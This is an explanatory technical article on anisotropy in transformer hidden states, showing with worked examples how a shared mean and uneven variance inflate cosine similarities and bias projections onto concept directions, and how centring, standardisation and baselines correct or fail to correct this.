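# Anisotropy in transformer hidden states: inflated cosine similarity and misleading projections onto concept directions

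## Hidden states, cosine similarity and concept directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers updates these lists, and the last layer predicts the next token. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. A list of d numbers is also a vector, or an arrow in d-dimensional space, so researchers studying how language models work often measure the angle between two hidden states, or how far one extends along a direction that represents truth, refusal or a personality trait.

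In many models, the hidden states of unrelated texts point in nearly the same direction. This uneven spread of directions is called anisotropy. Two hidden states can therefore have high cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to their content.

### How a transformer builds a hidden state

A transformer first looks up the embedding of each input token, a vector stored for that token in the vocabulary. Each layer then computes an update from the current states and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Its width d ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A hidden state is the value of the stream at one layer and one token.

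A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. In the models that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examines, attention adds its output first and the MLP then works from the updated stream, so the contribution of the whole layer is just the state after it minus the state before it. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write both parts together as one function F:

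$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

Layers only add to the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. So if an early layer adds the same vector to every token, every later state will contain that vector unless another layer cancels it.

"Norm" in the formula is a rescaling step. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the state by its root-mean-square size, $\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d}$, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. LayerNorm, the older version, also re-centres the state before rescaling it, as *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) notes. To re-centre a state, LayerNorm subtracts the average of its d coordinates, a single number, from each of them. The centring used against anisotropy instead subtracts a whole vector, the average state over many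 texts. A model with LayerNorm can therefore have a large common mean vector, most of which remains after normalisation.

Only the layer's input is normalised. The residual stream itself is not, and its length grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains this growth with a simple argument. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the squared length of the sum averages L, so the length grows like √L. Real layers are not independent once training has started. *Peri-LN* (2025) tracked hidden states on 1,000 samples of Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and reports that variance grows roughly linearly with depth at initialisation, consistent with that argument, but exponentially after training. The original Transformer had less of this growth because it normalised the stream after each addition, a design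 in which *KiteNorm* (2026) describes renewed interest. In the now usual arrangement, later layers get inputs of a standard size but have to change a stream that keeps growing, which, according to *SiameseNorm* (2026), dilutes their relative contribution.

### Dot product, length, cosine similarity and projection

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. Both of these vectors have length √(9 + 16) = 5.

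Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For two vectors of length 5 with a dot product of 24, it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Projection measures how far a vector extends along a given direction. To project (3, 4) onto the direction (4, 3), we scale the direction to length 1, which gives (0.8, 0.6), and then take the dot product: 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. This equals the length of (3, 4) times the cosine of the angle between them, 5 × 0.96.

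Doubling the first vector shows how the two measures differ:

| Vector | Length | Dot product with (4, 3) | Cosine with (4, 3) | Projection onto (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 48 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Projection depends on the length of the hidden state, whereas cosine similarity does not. One argument for preferring cosine similarity is that the next layer receives a normalised input, so its computation, as McClendon and colleagues put it, depends on the direction of the state far more than on its scale. But many studies use projections, which are affected by the growth of the stream. In the toy case of independent unit vectors, the stream has length 2 after four layers and length 8 after sixty-four. If the state keeps a cosine of 0.5 with some direction, its projection onto that direction grows from 1 to 4 between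 those layers, even though the state has not turned towards it.

### Describing many hidden states at once

The hidden states of a thousand texts at one layer can be pictured as a cloud of points. The centre of the cloud is the mean, found by averaging each coordinate. The variance along a coordinate, or any other direction, is the average squared distance from the mean in that direction, and the standard deviation is its square root. Covariance measures whether two coordinates vary together. It is positive if texts with a high value in one tend to have a high value in the other, and negative if they tend to have a low one. The covariance matrix is the table of covariances for every pair of coordinates, and the variance along any direction can be computed from it.

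The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud varies most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. For a cigar-shaped cloud, the first component runs along the cigar's length. If it accounts for 60% of the total variance, most of the variation between states at that layer lies along a single line.

This line need not correspond to anything interesting. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, plotted the hidden states of true and false statements along their top two principal components, after subtracting the mean of each dataset. For simple statements in the larger LLaMA-2 models (an open-weight family from Meta), true and false statements separated clearly when the states came from the full stop. When the states came from the last word instead, the top components sometimes reflected the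 word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

### Concept directions

Elhage and colleagues observe that the architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. (A few coordinates do become exceptional during training.) So if the model represents a concept in a simple way, the concept may well have a direction but need not have its own coordinate. A concept direction is a vector in hidden-state space that researchers take to stand for a concept.

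The most common recipe is the difference in means. One collects texts with the concept and texts without it, runs the model on both sets, records the hidden states at a chosen layer and token position, averages each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

With paired texts, the difference in means equals the average of the differences within pairs, as Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers. They recommend using pairs where possible, such as the same question preceded by different instructions, because a difference in means picks up everything that differs between the two sets. In the statements that Marks and Tegmark wrote about cities and countries, for example, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the model gave to the text, so a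 direction computed from those statements alone might represent "likely text". In the negated versions the correlation was −0.63 (after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France), so Marks and Tegmark also trained on the original and negated statements together.

One can also train a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, and use its weights as the direction, or take the first principal component of the differences between pairs. Both methods have weaknesses. Marks and Tegmark show that the direction found by logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction, because the tilt reduces interference from another feature that is not orthogonal to the truth direction. Wehner and colleagues report the objection that the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, need not be the direction that separates the two groups.

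In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the hidden states within each story from the fiftieth token on, averaged the results over that emotion's stories, and subtracted the mean across emotions. Confounds unrelated to emotion could sway these directions, so they took the top principal components of the hidden states on emotionally neutral text, enough to cover half the variance there, and removed them from the directions. This reduced noise from token to token, but they say the qualitative findings hold without it.

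People take three readings from directions like these, and the rest of the subject turns on whether the readings are sound.

To measure how strongly an input shows a concept, researchers project the input's hidden state onto the concept's direction, or take the cosine between the two, and read a larger value as more of the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues varied the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, and the values for their emotion directions changed with the dose although the wording hardly did. They also took the cosines for twelve scenarios that each imply an emotion without naming it, and the matching direction generally stood out. However, all twelve scenarios, including a break-in and stolen credit at work, raised the value for "loving". They attribute this to the assistant's tendency to respond with empathy, which may be right, but a component common to all hidden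 states at that token could produce the same pattern.

To find the layer at which a concept appears, researchers compute the direction at every layer and look for the depth at which the values rise or the two groups separate. In the LLaMA-2 models, the true/false structure emerged rapidly in early-middle layers, but it emerged later for statements that join two claims with "and".

To test whether two concepts are related, researchers take the cosine between their directions or compare the axes along which the data separate. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the axis for statements about cities and the axis for their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became orthogonal, and were aligned in later layers. They suggest that the model moves from representing something like "these two words are closely associated" towards a more general notion of truth.

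Anisotropy can make projections onto a concept direction misleading even when the direction is real. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" direction to the hidden states for some activities, the model's preference score for those activities rose by an average of 212 Elo points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They scaled the addition to the average length of the residual stream at that layer because length varies. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learns to separate true from false statements when trained on data where true statements tend to occur alongside other true ones.

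### What an isotropic space would give

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.3 is high depends on the typical cosine between unrelated vectors. The simplest case is an isotropic space, where vectors are spread evenly in all directions.

Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, gives a short derivation of the answer. Take two independent random vectors of length 1. Since no direction is special, one may rotate the space until the first vector is (1, 0, …, 0), and the cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the second vector. That coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages zero. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is favoured, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

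$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In an isotropic space, the cosine between unrelated vectors has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.051 for the 384-dimensional sentence vectors in Kopteva's study and 0.016 for d = 4096. At d = 4096, nearly all unrelated pairs would have cosines between −0.05 and 0.05. A cosine of 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, so even a value that small would suggest that two vectors are related.

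The rule also applies to projections if we multiply by the state's length. The projection of a state $h$ onto a random direction averages zero with a spread of $\|h\|/\sqrt{d}$, which is also the root-mean-square size that RMSNorm divides by. A state of length 64 in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a projection of magnitude about 1 onto an unrelated direction.

Anisotropy is the departure from this even spread. The hidden states may be centered far from the origin, stretched along a few principal components, or both. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures anisotropy by the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen words. This average would be zero in an isotropic space and approaches 1 as the vectors crowd into what the paper calls a narrow cone. It was above zero in almost every layer of the three language models studied. The paper also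 shows that the meaning of other cosine similarities depends on this average. Suppose the hidden states of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, this would mean that context barely affects the word's representation. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, it means that context affects the representation strongly, because the word's own occurrences are less alike than random words are.

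When all hidden states point partly in the same direction, a concept direction that overlaps with this shared direction gives a high or low projection for every input, so a large projection may have nothing to do with the concept. A rise in the projection at some depth may also be unrelated to the concept, because both the shared direction and the length of the states change from layer to layer. Similarly, two concept directions can have a high cosine similarity because both contain part of the same few dominant directions, regardless of what the concepts have in common.

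## How a shared mean and uneven variance distort cosines and projections

Take the hidden states at one layer over a broad sample of text. Their average is the common mean vector μ, and each state is the sum of μ and a part x that varies from token to token:

$$h = \mu + x$$

Each hidden state is the sum of μ, the mean over all states, and x, that state's deviation from the mean. If μ is long compared with x, all states point in roughly the same direction, so their cosines with one another are high. If x varies far more in a few directions than in the rest, those directions largely determine the cosines, even when μ is zero. Correcting one of these problems can leave the other in place.

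### Why unrelated states have a high cosine

Let h = μ + x and h′ = μ + x′ be states from two unrelated texts. Their dot product has four terms:

$$h\cdot h' = \|\mu\|^2 + \mu\cdot x + \mu\cdot x' + x\cdot x'$$

The last three terms average zero, because x and x′ are independent and each averages zero. The dot product therefore averages ‖μ‖². By the same argument, the squared length of a state averages ‖μ‖² + E‖x‖², where E stands for the average. If all states have nearly the same length, dividing the first quantity by the second gives the expected cosine:

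$$\mathbb{E}\cos(h,h') \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}$$

The right-hand side, R, is the share of the average squared length that comes from the common mean. For example, suppose μ has length 30 and x typically has length 10. Then R = 900/(900 + 100) = 0.90, so unrelated inputs have an average cosine of 0.90.

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive a more general formula for a common practice, which is to average the states of all tokens in a text before taking cosines. They assume that the tokens are independent and that x has the same variance σ² in each of the d coordinates, so that E‖x‖² = σ²d. Averaging over m tokens leaves μ as it was but divides the average squared length of the varying part by m. The share that comes from the common mean then rises from R to

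$$R_m = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/m}$$

For one text of m tokens and another of n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately √(R_m R_n), which equals R when m = n = 1. Longer texts therefore have higher cosines with all other texts. Mitra and Kumar confirmed this using random vectors in 4,096 dimensions with ‖μ‖ = 10 and σ = 1. For those values, the formula gives 0.02 for two single vectors and 0.71 for two averages of 100 vectors each. In four code models, the ratio of token counts alone explained 52–75% of the variance in a cosine-based measure of how close Python is to other programming languages.

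They also write that the effect of text length grows with anisotropy, but by their own formula this is true only up to a point. Text length matters most when the common mean has an intermediate norm, because the cosines stay near zero at any text length if there is no common mean and are near 1 from the first token if its norm is very large.

The approximation R assumes that the two states in a pair are independent and that all states have nearly the same length. Tokens from the same text violate the first assumption because they share a topic, so x·x′ tends to be positive and their cosine exceeds R. When lengths vary, a few extremely long states can dominate μ while hardly affecting the cosine of a typical pair. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) addresses a similar difficulty in deriving the expected cosine between an image vector and a text vector, and uses a bound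 because the expected length is intractable. If every state is first scaled to length 1, the expected cosine of independent pairs exactly equals the squared length of the average scaled state, so it can never be negative.

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, report a quantity that allows a rough check of the formula. Their mean-norm ratio is the length of the average state divided by the average length of the states:

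$$\frac{\|\mathbb{E}\,h\|}{\mathbb{E}\|h\|}$$

When lengths are nearly constant, the square of this ratio is R. In the invented example, the ratio is 30/31.6 = 0.95, and its square is 0.90. Diera and colleagues computed both the ratio and the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs at every layer of three code models. The table gives the lowest and highest values over layers, with the squares added:

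| Model | Mean-norm ratio | Its square | Random-pair cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.84–0.95 |

The last two columns agree to within 0.02. Each vector is an average over all tokens of a program, so the values are probably higher than they would be for single tokens.

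The cosine depends on the length of μ relative to that of x. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether the cosine and the length of μ rise and fall together across layers. In models that read subword tokens they generally did, except in GPT-2. An exception is not surprising, since μ can grow from one layer to the next while the cosine falls, if x grows faster.

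A common mean also compresses the differences between cosines. Suppose that x and x′ have equal lengths and are at right angles to μ. Then

$$\cos(h,h') = R + (1-R)\cos(x,x')$$

With R = 0.90, two states whose varying parts are identical have a cosine of 1, and two whose varying parts are exact opposites still have a cosine of 0.80, so the range of possible cosines is a tenth as wide as the usual −1 to 1. The shared mean doesn't change how pairs rank by cosine, so it distorts comparisons less than the average cosine of 0.90 suggests. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) argue similarly in *All Bark and No Bite* that a single coordinate with a large, nearly constant value raises every cosine, but the differences between cosines still come from the other coordinates.

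### The offset in a projection

For a concept direction v of length 1, the projection splits in the same way:

$$h\cdot v = \mu\cdot v + x\cdot v$$

The first term is the same offset for every input at that layer, so zero is not a neutral value and a positive projection does not mean the concept is present.

Continuing the example, let v have a cosine of 0.1 with μ. The offset is 30 × 0.1 = 3. Let the concept itself contribute +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. The raw projections are then 4 and 2, both positive. Now let the next layer double the length of every state without turning any of them:

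| | Concept present | Concept absent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection, first layer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Raw projection, next layer | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Offset removed, first layer | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Offset removed, next layer | 2 | −2 | 4 |

It would be wrong to conclude from the raw values that all inputs have the concept, or that all of them have twice as much of it one layer later. Removing the offset fixes the signs, but the gap still doubles. Dividing by the standard deviation of the projections at each layer would also correct the doubling.

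Using cosines instead of projections removes the doubling but not the offset. The states have a length of about √1000 = 31.6, so an offset of 3 corresponds to a cosine of 3/31.6 ≈ 0.095. In 4,096 dimensions, that is six times the isotropic spread of 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three times the spread as the threshold for significance, because over 99.7% of random pairs fall within it. By this standard, even inputs without the concept would count as significant, with a cosine of 2/31.6 ≈ 0.063. The 0.095 shows only that v overlaps with μ, and because it is the same for every input, it carries no information about any of them.

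Random directions have offsets too, not only directions like v that have a cosine of 0.1 with μ. In 4,096 dimensions, the projection of μ onto a random unit vector typically has a magnitude of about 30/64 = 0.47, while that of x is about 10/64 = 0.16. The offset is typically three times the variation between inputs, so along many random directions, nearly every input's projection has the same sign.

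Subtracting the offset makes zero the average projection in the sample, not the value that indicates the concept is absent. Suppose the concept contributes +1 when present and −1 when absent, and a tenth of the sampled texts have it. The average contribution is then −0.8, so the centred projections are +1.8 with the concept and −0.2 without it.

### Uneven variance without a common mean

Now suppose μ is zero and each state has 100 coordinates. The first is +10 or −10 with equal odds, and the other 99 vary independently with a variance of 1. The squared length of a state is about 100 + 99 = 199. For two unrelated states, the first coordinate contributes +100 or −100 to the dot product, while the other 99 contribute about zero, with a standard deviation of about 10. The cosine is therefore close to ±100/199, or about ±0.50, with the sign depending on whether the first coordinates match in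 sign. If all 100 coordinates had equal variance, the cosines would center on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

The general rule appears in a quantum-computing paper, *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026). For vectors with zero mean, covariance matrix Σ and nearly constant length,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\right] \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}$$

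where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and d_eff is the effective dimension. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, tr(Σ) is simply the sum of their variances and tr(Σ²) the sum of the squared variances. The example gives 199²/10,099 ≈ 3.9. Its cosines are thus about as large as those in an isotropic space of four dimensions, although the states have 100 coordinates. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name participation ratio. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if the variance is even.

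The usual measure of anisotropy, the average cosine between random pairs, does not detect this problem, because cosines of +0.50 and −0.50 average to zero. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three clouds of points in the plane, all with zero mean. The variance is 1 along one axis in every cloud, and 1, 3 or 75 along the other. All three count as perfectly isotropic by the average cosine, even the last, which is almost a line. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the average cosine reflects where the cloud is centred and does not measure isotropy. They define isotropy as equal variance in all directions, so a cloud can be perfectly isotropic even when all its cosines are close to 1.

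This is partly a dispute over a word, but it matters in practice because a researcher who reports only the average cosine has tested for a common mean and not for uneven variance. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both the average cosine and IsoScore, which is computed from the covariance matrix.

Uneven variance also hides real similarity. Two states from the example that have opposite signs on the first coordinate but agree on the other 99 have a cosine of (−100 + 99)/199, or almost zero. A pair with nothing in common except the sign of the first coordinate has a cosine of 0.50. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which concerns a test for social bias in word vectors, warns that vectors can look more similar than their meanings are and that differences along low-variance directions are obscured. Uneven variance can therefore make a measured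 bias too large or too small, depending on the words in the test.

Centring does nothing here, since the mean is already zero. Standardisation does help. It replaces each coordinate by

$$z_i = \frac{h_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that coordinate. In the example, it divides the first coordinate by 10. All 100 then have a variance of 1, and the cosines fall back to a spread of 0.1 around zero. Timkey and van Schijndel saw the limits of centring in the final layers of GPT-2 and of XLNet, another language model from 2019, where one to three outlier dimensions still drove the differences between cosines after they had subtracted the mean.

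Standardisation works only because the excess variance is in a single coordinate. If we rotate the same cloud so that the dominant direction is an equal mixture of all 100 coordinates, each coordinate has a variance of 1.99. Standardisation then divides them all by the same number, which leaves every cosine at about ±0.50. Whitening, which equalises the variance along all directions, would correct the rotated cloud as well.

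### Readings that survive an offset

Anything computed by subtracting one state from another is immune to a constant offset, because μ cancels. This includes the distance between two states, the gap between their projections, and the difference in means:

$$(\mu + a) - (\mu + b) = a - b$$

Here a and b are the averages of x over texts with and without the concept. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* that centring therefore leaves such directions unchanged.

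Adding 3 to every projection also does not change their order, so it does not change AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher value than a random input without it, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In the example with projections of 4 and 2, it is 1 with or without the offset. Correlations do not change either, so the finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that emotion values changed with the dose of Tylenol does not depend on where zero lies. A linear classifier can absorb the offset during training if it has a constant term, but not if its threshold is fixed at zero.

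The next table shows how adding the same vector to every state at a layer, or doubling every state, affects common readings.

| Reading | Same vector added | All states doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a raw projection | can change | same |
| Size of a raw projection | changes | doubles |
| Gap between two projections | same | doubles |
| Ranking by projection, AUROC | same | same |
| Distance between two states | same | doubles |
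| Cosine between two states | changes | same |
| Difference in means | same | same direction, twice as long |
| Cosine between two differences in means | same | same |

Uneven variance can damage rankings as well. If v has a component of 0.2 along the coordinate that takes the values +10 and −10, that coordinate adds +2 or −2 to each projection, on top of roughly +1 or −1 from the concept. Inputs with the concept then get roughly 3 or −1, and inputs without it get roughly 1 or −3. If the coordinate and the concept are independent and nothing else varies, AUROC is 0.75, although the concept signal is as clear as before.

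### When the offset varies

All of this holds only while every input has the same μ. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) gives a finer decomposition of the state of the token at position t in text c:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The second term is the average deviation of all tokens at that position, the third is the average deviation of all tokens in that text, and the last is the remainder. The projections onto v of a token at position 5 and a token at position 50 therefore differ partly by (pos₅ − pos₅₀)·v, which has nothing to do with the concept. The position effect is often largest at the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between tokens in first position, compared with 0.62 (GPT-2) and 0.56 (RoBERTa)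 between tokens in other positions.

Prompt format and language can shift the mean in the same way. Suppose the inputs with the concept are chat messages with an offset of 3, and the inputs without it are plain text with an offset of 6. The projections are 3 + 1 = 4 and 6 − 1 = 5, so the ranking is backwards and AUROC is 0. If the offsets were swapped, AUROC would be 1, but it would also be 1 if v contained no concept signal. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version carries the same risk, because fine-tuning may move μ and so shift every input's projection by the same amount.

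Zeng and colleagues corrected for a large shift of this kind in models that generate both text and images. In the middle layers of UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model, the average cosine was 0.75 between two random text tokens, 0.74 between two image tokens, and 0.65 between a text token and an image token. In Emu3.5, another model they studied, the states of text tokens were about 19 times as long as those of image tokens, so a plain average over both would mostly reflect text. They therefore scaled every state to length 1 and then subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean.

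Dividing by length can also mislead, because it can change the order of the inputs. Suppose input A has a projection of 4 and a length of 40, and input B has a projection of 3.6 and a length of 30. B then has the higher cosine with v, 0.12 against 0.10, despite its lower projection. If 3 of each projection is offset, the concept contributes 1 to A and 0.6 to B. Dividing only these contributions by the lengths gives 0.025 for A and 0.020 for B, which puts A ahead again. B had the higher cosine because the same offset was divided by a smaller length.

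### Comparing two concepts

The cosine between the average states for two concepts is a poor test of whether the concepts are related. Averaging over many texts removes most of the variation in x but leaves μ intact, so this cosine is even more inflated than the cosine between single states. Suppose ‖μ‖ = 30 and two unrelated concepts each add a vector of length 1, at right angles to μ and to each other. The cosine between the averages is then 900/901 ≈ 0.999. Subtracting from each average the average over matching texts without the concept cancels μ, and the cosine becomes zero.

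Zeng and colleagues compared both methods in UniAR, using 100 happy/sad sentence pairs and 100 happy/sad image pairs. The average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. After scaling and centring, the average happy image and the average happy sentence had a cosine of −0.34. Subtracting the midpoint puts the two means exactly opposite each other, which pushes such values below zero. The happy-minus-sad directions from images and from text still had a cosine of 0.47. For small versus large objects, the corresponding cosine was −0.02.

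Zeng and colleagues compare the cosine of 0.47 with the standard deviation of 0.016 expected under isotropy, which puts it about 30 standard deviations from zero. This probably overstates how unusual the cosine is. If the variance is uneven enough to reduce the effective dimension to 100, the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.47 is fewer than five standard deviations from zero. Still, the near-zero cosine for object size is some evidence against a shared direction that inflates every comparison.

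Two directions computed as differences in means can look similar because both contain the same unwanted component. If the earlier coordinate that is +10 or −10 is positive in 55% of the texts with a concept and 45% of those without, its average is +1 in one set and −1 in the other, so it adds 2 to the difference in means. A concept that contributes +1 when present and −1 when absent also adds 2, along its own direction. Two unrelated concepts whose data have this same slight imbalance therefore have directions with a cosine of 0.50. Standardising the states first would shrink the unwanted component from 2 to 0.2 and the cosine to about 0.01, provided that the concepts lie along coordinates of ordinary variance.

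Part of the common mean can also remain after the subtraction. If the states of texts with the concept are 5% longer than those of other texts, the subtraction leaves 0.05μ, a vector of length 1.5. When this happens for both concepts, the cosine between their directions is about 2.25/6.25 = 0.36.

Reusing one set of neutral texts for both concepts has a similar effect, because the set's sampling error enters both directions. If the directions consisted only of sampling error from sets of equal size, their expected cosine would be 0.5. Subtracting the mean over many concepts, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with 171 emotions, nearly removes this effect.

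*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found this kind of leak in a speech model. It computed emotion directions first from recordings of ten speakers, then from two separate groups of speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices. With separate speakers, one group's "angry" direction had a cosine of 0.65 with the other group's "angry" direction and 0.60 with its "surprise" direction, so the comparison barely distinguishes the two emotions. For "sad", the gap between the matching direction and the nearest other emotion was much larger, at 0.58.

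## How anisotropy varies across layers and models

In 2019, Ethayarajh measured anisotropy layer by layer in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. ELMo is a recurrent network with two layers, and the versions of BERT and GPT-2 he used are transformers with twelve. BERT is an encoder, so a token's hidden state can depend on the words before and after it. In GPT-2, which is a decoder like most current chat models, it can depend only on that token and earlier ones.

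He ran sentences from sentence-similarity datasets through each model, sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random, and averaged the cosines between their hidden states. In GPT-2, this average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose faster with each layer, reaching almost 1 in the last. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher averages in higher layers, except that BERT's penultimate layer was much more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds vectors from spelling and ignores context, had an average near zero.

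These results suggest that inflated cosines are mainly a problem of late layers. Later measurements agree for some models and disagree for others.

### Subtracting the random-pair baseline

To measure how strongly context affects a word's hidden state, Ethayarajh took the average cosine between occurrences of the same word in different sentences, which he calls self-similarity. He then subtracted the average cosine between random words at the same layer. In the earlier example, the raw value is 0.95 and the baseline is 0.99, so the adjusted self-similarity is −0.04.

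After this adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities although they have few distinct meanings, so the variety of a word's contexts seems to matter more than its number of senses. With the same adjustment, words in the same sentence were no more alike than random words in GPT-2, despite their high raw cosines, but were more alike than random words at every layer of BERT.

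Subtraction removes the offset from a cosine but leaves the compression. In the previous section's formula for compressed cosines, R + (1 − R)cos(x, x′), subtracting the baseline R leaves

$$(1-R)\cos(x,x')$$

Suppose that two occurrences of a word have varying parts with a cosine of 0.5 in two different layers:

| Baseline | Raw cosine | After subtraction | After also dividing by 1 − baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
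| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The adjusted value is forty times smaller in the second of the two layers, although the varying parts are equally similar in both. In GPT-2's last layer, the baseline is almost 1, so the adjusted self-similarity of words could hardly be anything but close to zero. Ethayarajh describes these words as almost maximally context-specific because of that low value. Comparisons among layers 2 to 8 do not have this problem, because the baseline stays near 0.6.

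### Are late layers the most anisotropic?

Two later studies did not find the exception at BERT's penultimate layer. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, also sampled 1,000 words per layer and found that BERT's average cosine rose at every layer. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, also found a steady rise, with a spike at the very end. The disagreement may come from the word samples, since Bihani and Rayz used only nouns, verbs and adjectives with several senses, while Ethayarajh included words like "the".

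In decoders, the way anisotropy changes across layers differs between model families. Feng and colleagues measured Llama models on target words from a word-sense dataset. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three models and compared each prompt's last-token state, leaving out the final layer. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* compared 1,000 random pairs of tokens per layer, separately for each of 30 languages, in nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families.

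| Models | States compared | Average cosine from early to late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B, Llama-2-7B | Words in sentences | Sharp jump at the second layer, then a drop, a fairly flat middle and a rise at the end |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Last tokens of different prompts | About 0.2 throughout |
| Pythia-6.9B | Last tokens of different prompts | About 0.8 throughout |
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B and 12B) | Tokens in the same language | High in most layers, then a steep drop at the last |

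Early and middle layers can be anisotropic too. In Pythia, the common mean accounts for about four fifths of the squared length of a typical hidden state at every depth measured. Even the cosine similarity of 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B is about thirteen times the standard deviation of 0.016 expected in an isotropic space of 4,096 dimensions.

How anisotropy changes across layers also depends on which states are compared. Schulte and Rügamer contrast their flat profile for Llama with a 2025 study by Viswanathan and colleagues, which found that cosine similarity between tokens in the same prompt rises with depth. These tokens exchange information through attention at every layer, so Schulte and Rügamer expect them to become more alike, regardless of whether tokens from unrelated texts do.

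Averaging over tokens can produce an even larger difference. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the states of all tokens in decoder models and found a cosine of about 1.000 for nearly every pair of words, including random pairs. A single token near the start had such large values that it dominated the average regardless of content, so the paper left out the first position. A reported cosine of 0.99 may thus reflect one token rather than the whole layer.

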